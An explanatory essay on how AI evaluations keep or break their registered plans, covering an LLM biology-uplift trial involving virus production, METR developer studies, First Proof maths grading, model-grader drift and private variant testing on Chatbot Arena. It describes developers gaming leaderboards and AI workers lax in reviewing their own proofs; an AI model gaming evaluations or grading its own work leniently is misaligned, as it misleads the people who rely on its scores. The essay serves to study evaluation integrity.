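Researchers can rarely repeat a trial with a second group of human participants. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran an eight-week trial with 153 people, almost none of whom achieved the outcome measured by its headline metric. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial and the changes the team made to its plan.

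### Novices in a laboratory

The team wanted to know whether LLMs help people with almost no laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Benchmarks suggested they might, although answering questions is different from working in a lab. According to a member of the trial team writing for METR, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

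The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and LLMs, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The preregistered headline metric was the share of participants who completed all three of the cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production tasks.

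Based on pilot work and simulation, the team assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without LLMs and 40.4% with them. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would then have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The assumptions implied that about 45 people would finish in total. Nine finished, five without LLMs (6.6%) and four with them (5.2%), and the p-value was 0.76.

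When a metric requires success on three tasks, a wrong assumption about any one of them can make the expected result wrong. For the internet group, the team had assumed success rates of 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. The actual rate in cell culture was close, at 55.3%. But if the true rate in cloning alone were 20%, and the other assumptions held, only 6.4% would complete the sequence. A group of subject experts and practised forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% without LLMs and 27% with them. Even if their forecasts had been right, the study would have needed about 115 people per group for 90% power.

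### What the team changed, and when

| When | Change | Bearing on the headline metric |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Lower standard for moving on from micropipetting | More people could attempt the three headline tasks |
| Before the first cloning sample | Required cloning yield cut fivefold | Cloning became easier to pass |
| Days 28 and 35 of 39 | LLM group received GPT-5, then Claude Opus 4.1 | The AI on trial changed |
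| After the last session, before unblinding | Required virus output cut fivefold | Virus production became easier to pass |
| Before unblinding | Fisher's exact test replaced a z-test | Significance became harder to reach |

The team's decision to lower the micropipetting standard on day 2 is easy to defend. Participants had to pass that task before starting any other, and few were passing. Without the change, many would have spent weeks unable to attempt the tasks the trial was about. Micropipetting was not part of the headline metric, the new standard applied to both groups, and nobody had yet completed a headline task. The change does narrow the claim slightly, because the completion rates now describe novices whom the team let past micropipetting on a lower standard.

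The cloning change is even less troubling because the original yield did not match the capacity of the equipment the team supplied, and no participant had submitted a sample before the change.

The change to the virus threshold calls for more caution, because the team lowered it after all the data were in. Hong and colleagues explain that participants had received too little material to reach the original target, and that the new one matched what the staff could achieve. That is a good reason, but staff could have discovered the problem before the trial by trying the task with the same amounts. The people who assessed and analysed the samples did not know who had used an LLM, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour one group. They could still have wanted to avoid a headline rate close to zero.

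A lower threshold can only increase the number of participants who finish, so at most four LLM users and five others would have finished under the original one. Even if all four LLM users had still passed and all five others had failed, Fisher's test would have given a p-value of 6.2%, so the original threshold would not have let the team claim that LLMs help either.

The change of test made a positive finding harder to reach. A z-test relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only nine people succeed. Fisher's exact test is a permutation test and doesn't need that approximation. If the nine had split seven to two in favour of LLMs, the z-test would have given a significant p-value of 0.045, and Fisher's test 0.086. In the extreme case of four to none, the z-test would have given 0.022. On the real data, the p-values were 0.64 and 0.76, far from significant on either test.

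When the team made this change, it knew that successes were rare but not which group they came from. It could have avoided the question by registering Fisher's test from the start, which would have reduced statistical power only slightly at the completion rates it expected.

**The new models** changed the treatment itself. LLM users had access to GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five. Everyone had started at the same time, and the whole LLM group could use each model when it became available, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. The result describes the effect of access to the leading models as they changed that summer, not the effect of any one model. Paskov and colleagues likewise say that a model change harms the comparison when some participants get the new version while others are still using the old one. Unannounced changes are also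 harder to handle. One of their interviewees noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, although its name was the same, and could no longer get access to the earlier version.

### The null result and the 1.4-fold estimate

LLM users completed the sequence 0.79 times as often as the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had designed the trial to detect a ratio of about 2.15. The trial did not find an increase that large, but the result does not rule one out, because 2.15 lies inside the interval.

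The same data look more reassuring in percentage points. The interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, so even its upper end is far below the 21.6 points the team had planned for. Both statements are correct, but the difference in points is small mainly because hardly anyone finished. A developer who wanted to call the model harmless would naturally quote the difference in points, so a protocol meant to rule out a dangerous effect has to set the scale in advance as well as the margin.

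Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that an LLM multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They label this analysis post hoc, so it is exploratory. It also concerns success on one hypothetical task, whereas the headline test measured completion of three real ones.

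For the three-task sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw count favoured the internet group. The model assumes that effects on different tasks are similar and pulls each estimate towards the common average. Nine completions provide little information, so the estimate for the sequence depends heavily on tasks such as cell culture, where 68.8% of LLM users succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group. This is a reasonable way to use so little data if LLMs help about equally with every task, but the participants' chat records suggest that they didn't. People obtained usable instructions for cell culture, but the LLMs often gave wrong answers about molecular cloning.

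Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that LLMs "were associated with a modest performance benefit". That wording is generous, because the interval runs from a quarter fewer successes to 2.6 times as many.

In the discussion, the team goes further and states that LLMs improved cell culture. The planned test on all participants gave a p-value of 0.059, just short of significance. A planned supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended nearly all sessions gave 0.025. LLM users also succeeded about six days sooner. But cell culture was one of four secondary tests, and a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125. The team decided against a correction because each task reflects a distinct skill, but running four tests still raises the chance of a false positive. An improvement in cell culture is plausible and worth testing separately.

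### What a rule for low completion would have altered

The team could not have added enough participants to give the headline metric adequate statistical power. If 6.6% of people finish without an LLM, a trial needs about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. All 153 participants had started in one batch. According to the METR post, the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year.

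A planned rule could have changed the metric instead, for example by making the number of procedural steps each person completed the headline metric if fewer than 15 people completed the sequence. Nine completions would have triggered the switch. Counting completions halfway through would have been misleading. The tasks opened in stages, and only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so few would have finished by then even in a trial that was going well. The count should have come after the last session, while the group labels were still hidden. That is late, but permissible for a blinded choice.

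With about 76 people per group, a one-sided test on steps would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and it might have found a significant difference. LLM users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, but the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. For individual tasks, the team's models gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that LLM users got further. A test combining the tasks could have come out on either side of the significance threshold. Nobody can design that test fairly now, because the step results are known.

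The result would have depended heavily on which substitute metric the rule named. Success in cell culture would have given the trial a second null result (p = 0.059). The team had registered intermediate milestones for each task, but placed them so late that many participants who made real progress never reached one. A fallback metric needs its own pilot with novices to check that enough of them will score between zero and the maximum.

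### When developers no longer want to work without AI

The outcome in the Active Site trial was too rare. METR's studies of software developers had problems with who took part and what they worked on.

In METR's first study, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That August, METR began a larger study with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Six months later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) announced that the larger study's data had become unreliable for estimating the effect of AI.

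More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Becker and colleagues think higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the two changes happened at the same time and their effects can't be separated in the data.

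Randomization doesn't correct for developers holding back tasks, because they do so before the tasks are randomized. Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on six of every ten tasks and by 50% on the other four, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 26%. If developers hold back the tasks with the 50% saving, a perfectly run experiment will measure 10%. That figure is right for the tasks in the study but is a poor estimate of the saving across all the developers' work.

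Other problems affected the comparison. Some developers were less likely to finish a task after learning they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the tasks they finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

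METR (2026) still published the raw results. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures a likely lower bound on the true speed-up.

That reading deserves some suspicion in principle, because researchers can always find faults in a result they disagree with, and METR did believe that AI had become more helpful. But the evidence for the fault came largely from recruitment records and surveys, and it points in a definite direction. METR was also modest in its conclusion. It did not replace the estimate with a larger one, and it called its data very weak evidence for the size of any increase. It could have used the developers' own reports of huge gains instead, but it had found such reports unreliable in its first study.

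METR could have set a limit on selection in its protocol in advance. A team can count how many invited developers decline, how many tasks developers hold back and how many they abandon without calculating the effect of AI. Abandoned tasks have to be counted separately for each condition, but those counts don't show how long the finished tasks took. For example, the protocol could have ruled out any claim about average productivity if more than a fifth of developers reported holding tasks back. Readers would then not have had to trust that METR would have discarded a more welcome result on the same grounds.

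METR listed six ways forward, each with a weakness. For example, assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but it would give even more of them a reason to refuse to take part and would have less statistical power. Shorter, better-paid experiments might keep more developers in the study. METR could also give everyone the same task.

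METR has since tried that last idea. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR research note, 30 November 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

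This design removes both kinds of selection that made the previous study unreliable, because participants cannot hold back tasks and none of them has to work without AI. But the pilot no longer measures the effect of having AI compared with not having it. The three results (19% slower, 18% faster, 1.8 times as fast) therefore do not form a trend, since the first two compare AI with no AI and the last compares two models on a single task. The 1.8 figure also depends on comparing progress at the eight-hour mark. If one group's progress levels off early, a comparison at four hours could give a quite different ratio, so a full study would have to set the comparison time beforehand.

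### A registered ban on rescuing a result

Smaller studies that use only models have fewer practical reasons to change their plans, and those plans can be much stricter. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, Panossian (2026) tested whether two LLMs write more similar programs from a psychological theory when they receive it as labelled instructions rather than as connected prose. Panossian sealed the plan with a timestamp before a public source of random numbers determined which format each slot in the experiment would get.

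The plan set 27 criteria, each of which had to hold under two ways of scaling the data and for two separate hypotheses, making 108 checks. If any one failed, the study as a whole would not support the theory. The plan also fixed the sentence Panossian could publish in each case and stated that an "attractive chart, subgroup, or near miss" could not replace the verdict.

Only 19 of the 108 checks passed. On one of the main measures for the second hypothesis, labelled instructions brought the two models' programs closer together by 0.52 under one scaling, above the 0.15 the plan required. The p-value of 0.00125 survived a Bonferroni correction for all 20 tests in the study. Under the other scaling, however, the same effect was only 0.07, and the plan gave no reason to prefer either. Panossian reported the registered verdict, "not supported", and then described the effect under both scalings.

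A rule this strict prevents false positives but can also reject real effects. If a real effect gave each check a 95% chance of passing, and the checks were independent, all 108 would pass only 0.4% of the time. The checks overlap heavily, so the true figure would be higher, but a useful effect could still easily fail. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about whether the format matters at all. This study would probably have failed a less strict rule too, since its other main measure was at chance level throughout.

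Panossian was less strict about another part of the plan. The test of each hypothesis had to pass 13 checks that it had run properly before its results could be judged, and failing any one ruled out a scientific conclusion. The test of the second hypothesis passed 12. It failed the other because Panossian repeated three runs that had timed out during a routine check of stored files, and the plan allowed each run only one attempt. The paper still calls the hypothesis "not supported" instead of "invalid", on the grounds that the timeouts happened before the program had read any data and that all the data files were intact.

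The technical argument is convincing, but Panossian departed from the plan, which had fixed the order of the checks so that nobody could decide afterwards whether a fault was fatal or minor. This did no harm here, because neither verdict supports a positive claim and the first hypothesis had already failed. If the result had been positive, the same reasoning would have allowed an invalid study to be reported as a discovery. Panossian could have followed the plan and lost nothing by reporting "invalid" as the registered verdict and then arguing for using the data anyway.

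### A p-value that moved by itself

Researchers can also see results early without intending an interim analysis. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked whether LLMs judge a patient's pain differently according to race or sex. They did not preregister either of their two studies. For the second, which covered 24 configurations of 17 models, they recorded the analysis script in version control before data collection finished. While testing the script, they looked at the output for the configurations already complete.

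One p-value, after Holm's correction, moved from 0.064 to 0.044 between two runs, although none of its data had changed. The script estimated each p-value from 10,000 random shuffles, and all the comparisons drew on the same stream of random numbers. Adding a new model shifted the stream, which gave every later comparison different shuffles. At a p-value of around 0.007, 10,000 shuffles leave a typical random error of about 0.0008. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of seven p-values by seven, which raises the error to about 0.006, enough to move a borderline result across the 5% threshold.

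Young and Matthews gave each comparison its own random numbers and raised the number of shuffles to 200,000, which cut the random error from shuffling to less than a quarter of its previous size. They made this change after seeing results, and it could decide whether a borderline difference counted as significant. It was still a good change because it applied to every comparison and nobody could predict which way it would move any of them. Rerunning the old script until a result looked right would have been dangerous. A protocol can prevent this by fixing the random seed and the number of shuffles in advance. A team can first test its script on invented data, which reveals nothing about the real results.

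Young and Matthews also added Beam, an open model released in October 2026, while they were collecting data. Six differences remained significant after correction within a single configuration, all favouring Black patients, and one of them came from Beam. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction across the whole study, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on Beam. When a study can add models as it runs, the number of chances to find a significant difference isn't fixed in advance, so the study-wide correction is more reliable.

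### How often medical trials switch outcomes

All these researchers disclosed what they had changed. Medical researchers often don't, despite their field's long experience with protocols. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at the University of Oxford, checked 67 trials published in five leading medical journals against their registry entries or protocols. On average, a trial correctly reported 76% of its planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added more than five new outcomes without declaring them. The project wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies that called for a correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

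COMPare accepted a change if the published report declared it. The Active Site trial does well by that standard, since Hong and colleagues report the registered primary outcome as primary, include the registered secondary outcomes, and date their amendments. But the standard covers honest reporting and not error rates, so a team that switched metrics after seeing the comparison would also pass if it admitted the switch.

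The studies described here come from researchers who wrote down what went wrong, so they can't show that AI researchers switch outcomes less often than medical researchers. A fair comparison would check every AI evaluation published over some period against its plan, as COMPare did for medical trials. That is mostly impossible for benchmarks at present, because Reuel and colleagues found none with a registered plan.

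## What graders may see

A team that keeps to its registered metric can still publish a biased number if the grading of outputs is biased. Automatic checks treat every output alike, but a person or a language model may score an answer higher or lower because of information other than the answer itself.

### Four things a grader might know

A grader who knows which system wrote an answer may read an unclear step charitably in one system's answer and look for a mistake in another's. A few such judgments can change a result. In the comparison of models A and B, programmers preferred B's repair on 270 of 500 tasks, a lead that could be due to chance. Three more verdicts for B would have made it 273 to 227, which is significant at the 5% level (p = 4.4%), and 500 pairs of programs are bound to include more than three close calls. The team therefore hid the models' names. Assessors in the Active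 Site trial likewise weren't told which participants had used an LLM.

Running totals matter most when the team may stop early. Suppose the team stakes 40% of its play money on A at each disputed task, and A has won 11 and lost two. The total is 14.6, and one more win would take it past 20, allowing the team to claim that A is better. The 5% limit on false positives assumes that two equally good models are equally likely to win the next disputed task, whatever happened before. A grader who knows the total and can guess which answer is A's may judge it a little more generously at this point, which would violate that assumption.

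When graders see each other's scores, the panel looks more reliable than it is. If two graders each make independent errors on 20% of pass-or-fail decisions, they agree 68% of the time and are both wrong 4% of the time. If the second grader copies the first one's verdict on half the answers, they agree 84% of the time and are both wrong 12% of the time. Copying would therefore help a panel pass a protocol that only requires a minimum level of agreement.

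A grader who knows the pass mark can distort the results even without knowing which system wrote each answer. Suppose the mark is 60 out of 100, and 12 of 100 answers deserve 58. A grader who doesn't like failing an answer over two points gives them all 60. The average score rises by only 0.24 points, but the pass rate rises by 12 percentage points. If most of the near misses come from one system, that system gets most of the benefit.

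### First Proof's second batch

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited about 30 expert referees, three for each of ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and results.

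The entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and check their work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. They produced 39 solutions. The editors gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and only the editors could see which system had produced each one. At a meeting on 4 and 5 June, two or three referees graded each solution as "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". The first two grades counted as passing. The editors turned the referees' recommendations into a single verdict for each solution. Five verdicts were essentially flawless, 12 were minor revisions, three were major revisions and 19 were rejections.

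Each problem had three referees, so they had little sense of how any system was doing across all ten. They were less well shielded from each other's opinions. The editors let them ask each other mathematical questions and told them to make their own judgments, but the referees of one solution to problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. Their debate could not change the score, since both grades count as failing.

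During the grading, some referees asked where one grade ended and the next began. The editors told them to choose minor revisions for a solution with an error or a gap if they were confident that a mathematician in the field could repair it without anyone needing to review the repair, and major revisions otherwise. The editors added that a comprehensible and correct solution should get at least minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations.

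Since minor revisions was the lowest passing grade, the editors had in effect ruled on the pass mark, and they did so knowing which system had written each answer. The published verdicts show how much depends on where that mark lies:

| Lowest passing grade | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Problems solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
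| Minor revisions (the actual mark) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Major revisions | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

The order of the systems hardly changes, but the number of problems that AI can solve goes from three to nine. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as six or seven, explaining that some answers fell on the edge of a "somewhat murky threshold".

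### How much the editors could have changed

The test for errors and gaps probably decided few passes, because the editors' summaries attribute almost all the minor revisions to poor exposition or citations. The editors' other instruction mattered more, because all three passing solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz without proper credit. The editors remarked that a journal would probably have rejected one of them at once if a human had submitted it. If copying had meant failure, ProofCouncil, UCLA and ChatGPT would each have lost a pass, and the number of problems solved would have fallen to six. But the instruction is hard to see as a favour to any system, because it applied to all of them and was in line with the editors' earlier request to give correctness the greatest weight.

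Problem 3 shows how difficult it can be to fix a pass mark beforehand. It asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and the mathematicians who set it had only a partial answer. ProofCouncil was the only system to pass, with a different partial answer. A rubric written in advance would have had to state how much of an unsolved question counts as solving it. The developers of another system met the same difficulty when they tried the second batch themselves. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine full solutions but ten passes, the tenth being a partial result on problem 3.

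The editors also assigned each solution two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Suppose a borderline solution has an even chance of passing with each referee, and one vote against is enough to fail it. It then passes 25% of the time with two referees and 12.5% with three. First Proof published no formula for combining the votes, so the real effect could have been smaller or absent.

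The two leading systems also fared differently when runs failed. Errors at OpenAI's end left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, and the editors left that entry blank. ChatGPT passed the same problem with an answer from a separate retry. There may be a good technical reason for this, since the errors outlasted ProofCouncil's timeout, but Abouzaid and colleagues do not give one. They write that ProofCouncil would plausibly have received a verdict of essentially flawless. Whoever decides on a retry should not know which system it affects.

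However, First Proof left an unusually complete public record. On 10 June, two days after grading ended, it published the problems, the solutions, the referee reports and the editors' decisions with their reasons. None of the editors' summaries describes referees disagreeing about whether a solution should pass, so the editors had little room to favour a system in the final verdicts. Anyone with the expertise can remove the names from the solutions again and regrade them.

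Publication makes bias easier to detect but doesn't prevent it, and few people can referee a proof about von Neumann algebras. First Proof could have addressed this with little effort by having someone who took no part in the grading keep the list matching animal names to systems until the editors had recorded all their verdicts. This is especially important for a project that accepts donations from AI companies. The same person could have asked referees to guess which system wrote each solution. With four systems, random guesses would be right about a quarter of the time, and a much higher rate would mean that the animal names did little to conceal which system wrote each solution.

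### What the third batch changed

The third batch went ahead as planned, with testing from 2 to 5 October 2026 and results on 14 October. Thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems. Under the plan in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), they again worked double blind but scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A plagiarised but correct proof could therefore score high on correctness and low on attribution, and reviewers no longer had to decide whether missing citations amounted to a minor revision.

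A numerical pass mark also replaced the verbal one. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. ProofCouncil got nine problems right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four, and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, got none. A number is easier to apply consistently than a phrase, but the result can still depend on how many referees there are. If one referee gives a solution 1 and another gives it 0, the average is exactly 0.5 and it passes. If a third referee also gives it 0, the average falls to 0.33 and it fails.

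First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Siege declined five of the ten problems and got zero for each. But the headline result is the number of correct solutions, to which wrong and missing answers both add nothing. Suppose one system answers all ten problems and gets five right, at 1 point each, and five wrong, at −1 each. Another answers five, with four right and one wrong. The first has more correct solutions, five to four, but the second has more points, three to zero. A developer can tune a system for either measure, but has to know beforehand which one matters.

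The separate scores also showed weaknesses that a single grade would have obscured. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

First Proof also announced that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in the previous batch. A count of nine would then imply seven in the previous batch, but ProofCouncil had six passes and one blank in the June verdicts. Counting the missing answer to problem 6 as solved would explain the difference. The comparison is rough because the problems, the underlying models and the pass mark had all changed.

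The editorial board still ran the systems and published its own scores. The published plan includes no step to hide the systems' names from the board, so the main weakness of the second batch seems to have remained.

### Criteria drift

The referees who asked about boundaries had run into a general problem. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named it *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). In their study, nine practitioners graded LLM outputs using a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down beforehand.

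Drift in a grader's standards does most harm when one model's repairs are all graded before the other's. Suppose a person grades all of A's repairs and then all of B's, and becomes lenient enough by the second half to pass an extra 5% of programs. B gains five points, which is more than A's three-point lead. If the repairs come in random order, each model gains about 2.5 points and the comparison stays fair, though both scores are too high when compared with a fixed pass mark.

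A *pilot set* lets much of the drift happen before it can affect the result. Graders practise on answers from outside the main evaluation, argue about the hard ones and revise the rubric, and then the team freezes it. How well this works depends on how common the awkward cases are. If 5% of answers raise a question that the rubric doesn't settle, 60 pilot answers will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only 1% do, the chance is about 45%. The pilot answers should also come from several systems, because different systems produce different kinds of nearly correct answers.

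Some questions will therefore come up after the rubric is frozen, and if nobody answers them, each grader has to settle them alone. The protocol can specify who rules on them. That person should see the puzzling answer without its author's name, the other scores or the running totals, and should record the ruling and apply it to every later case. Even then, the ruling may identify a system. Some of Momus's output in the second batch contained "Disclaimer" statements inserted by its own software, and a rule on how to grade those would in practice be a rule about Momus.

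If graders receive a ruling after grading 200 answers, they also need to regrade those 200. Abouzaid and colleagues don't mention asking referees to revisit grades given before the editors explained the boundary, although this would have been quick with at most four solutions per problem. Regrading has to cover passes as well as failures. Suppose 50 of 100 answers passed, and graders reverse one decision in ten on a second look because they are inconsistent. Regrading everything changes about five passes to failures and five failures to passes. Regrading only the failures adds about five passes through inconsistency alone. If regrading everything is too much work, the team can regrade only the answers the ruling could affect, provided that someone who can't see the grades picks them out.

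These remedies keep the comparison fair, but they can't show that the final criteria are right. If graders changed their minds for a good reason, the frozen rubric may measure the wrong thing. The frozen rubric's score is still the headline result, as with any defect found late, and the score under the better rubric is exploratory.

### Model graders and their own work

A language model can grade thousands of answers in random order without fatigue, and the team controls what it sees. The model should not see how an answer was produced, and above all it should not grade its own answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a system in which several AI workers propose mathematical results. Normally, a fresh copy of a model that has not seen the search behind a proof decides whether to accept the proof. In one experiment on the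 second-batch problems, the workers applied the same review instructions to their own proofs and rejected three of 831.

A fresh copy of the same model later re-examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, almost one in ten. One of the seven problems that had seemed solved no longer counted as solved. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true share of bad results could be higher or lower. The fresh copy may also have missed some of the same errors as the workers.

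### When the grader changes during the study

A model grader can change overnight, when its developer updates or withdraws it. Sunkavalli (2026) measured the size of such changes in *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preregistered audit from August 2026. Twelve LLMs each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and all but one of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Five pairs of models allowed a comparison between an older version and a newer one. On the Brazilian essays, the average score moved like this:

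| Change of grader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance, even after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest shift from an update was 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, about twice the effect that trials with people often aim to detect. If a team graded one system's essays before that update and another's after it, the second system would seem far worse even if the essays were equally good. Updates within a model family can also shift scores in opposite directions, as Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next.

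People usually check a model grader by correlating its scores with human scores, but correlation doesn't show how harsh or lenient the grader is. All twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average scores of the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points. Grading each essay several times and averaging makes the scores more stable but leaves the bias in place. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity while leaving agreement with human scores about the same. The data refuted this, and agreement clearly changed too in four of the five pairs.

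The provider withdrew access to one grader, Claude Sonnet 4, between the Portuguese and English parts of the study. The plan had ruled out substitutes for models in the version comparisons, so Sunkavalli kept its complete Portuguese scores and reported no English ones. Without that rule, it would have been tempting to replace it with whichever model gave similar results.

A team can watch for changes by having the grader rescore the same few *anchor* answers at intervals. In the audit, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, took about 100. Anchors with human scores can also correct a grader's severity, though only on average. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting it with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. These tests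 of remedies were not part of the registered plan, so they are exploratory.

When a model gives several scores in one reply, a good overall impression can raise all of them, which is called a halo effect. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the effect in Sunkavalli's test. The human reviewers in First Proof's third batch gave three scores to the same solution, so their marks for exposition may have influenced their marks for correctness, or the reverse.

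An AI evaluation can avoid this problem more easily than most essay marking can, because the team can store every output and grade them all at the end, in random order, with one version of the grader. The protocol then also has to name a replacement in case that version becomes unavailable. If that happens partway through grading, the replacement should regrade every output, including those already scored.

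## What developers and funders may see

Suppose the team comparing models A and B has registered its headline metric, tasks fully solved at the first attempt, and grades every repair fairly. A's developer can still improve A's standing if it sees results before anyone else. It can test ten versions of A and enter only the one with the best score, though luck will usually have inflated that score. If it learns which tasks A failed, it can train A on similar ones, which will raise the score even if A gets no better at other repairs. The developer can also withdraw A from comparisons A is losing, or announce A's score just before B's next version appears.

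The developer can also press the team to lead with another number on which A wins easily, such as cost per solved task. Readers who have the registered protocol can spot that but not the rest, because the report may follow the protocol exactly in those cases.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

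In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some developers were testing several unnamed variants at once and publishing a score only for the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. They counted ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

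To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, because each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, and two identical models measured with that margin will differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from this noise.

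The size of the benefit is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation that assumes the variants are equally good supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the highest score among 50 variants would be about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the highest among 27 would be about 22 points too high. Larger gains require variants that voters actually prefer.

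LMArena considers those gains legitimate, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also argues that private tests give the community early access to new models and a say in which ones developers release. That argument is reasonable as long as the public gets the model that won the votes. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

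Private tests also give developers data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM grader, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

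Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena, the operator, relies on developers for new models to test. LMArena denies favouring large companies and says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows.

The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. This table compares the paper's five recommendations with Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as it stood in October 2026:

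| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the scores of unreleased models privately and may withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
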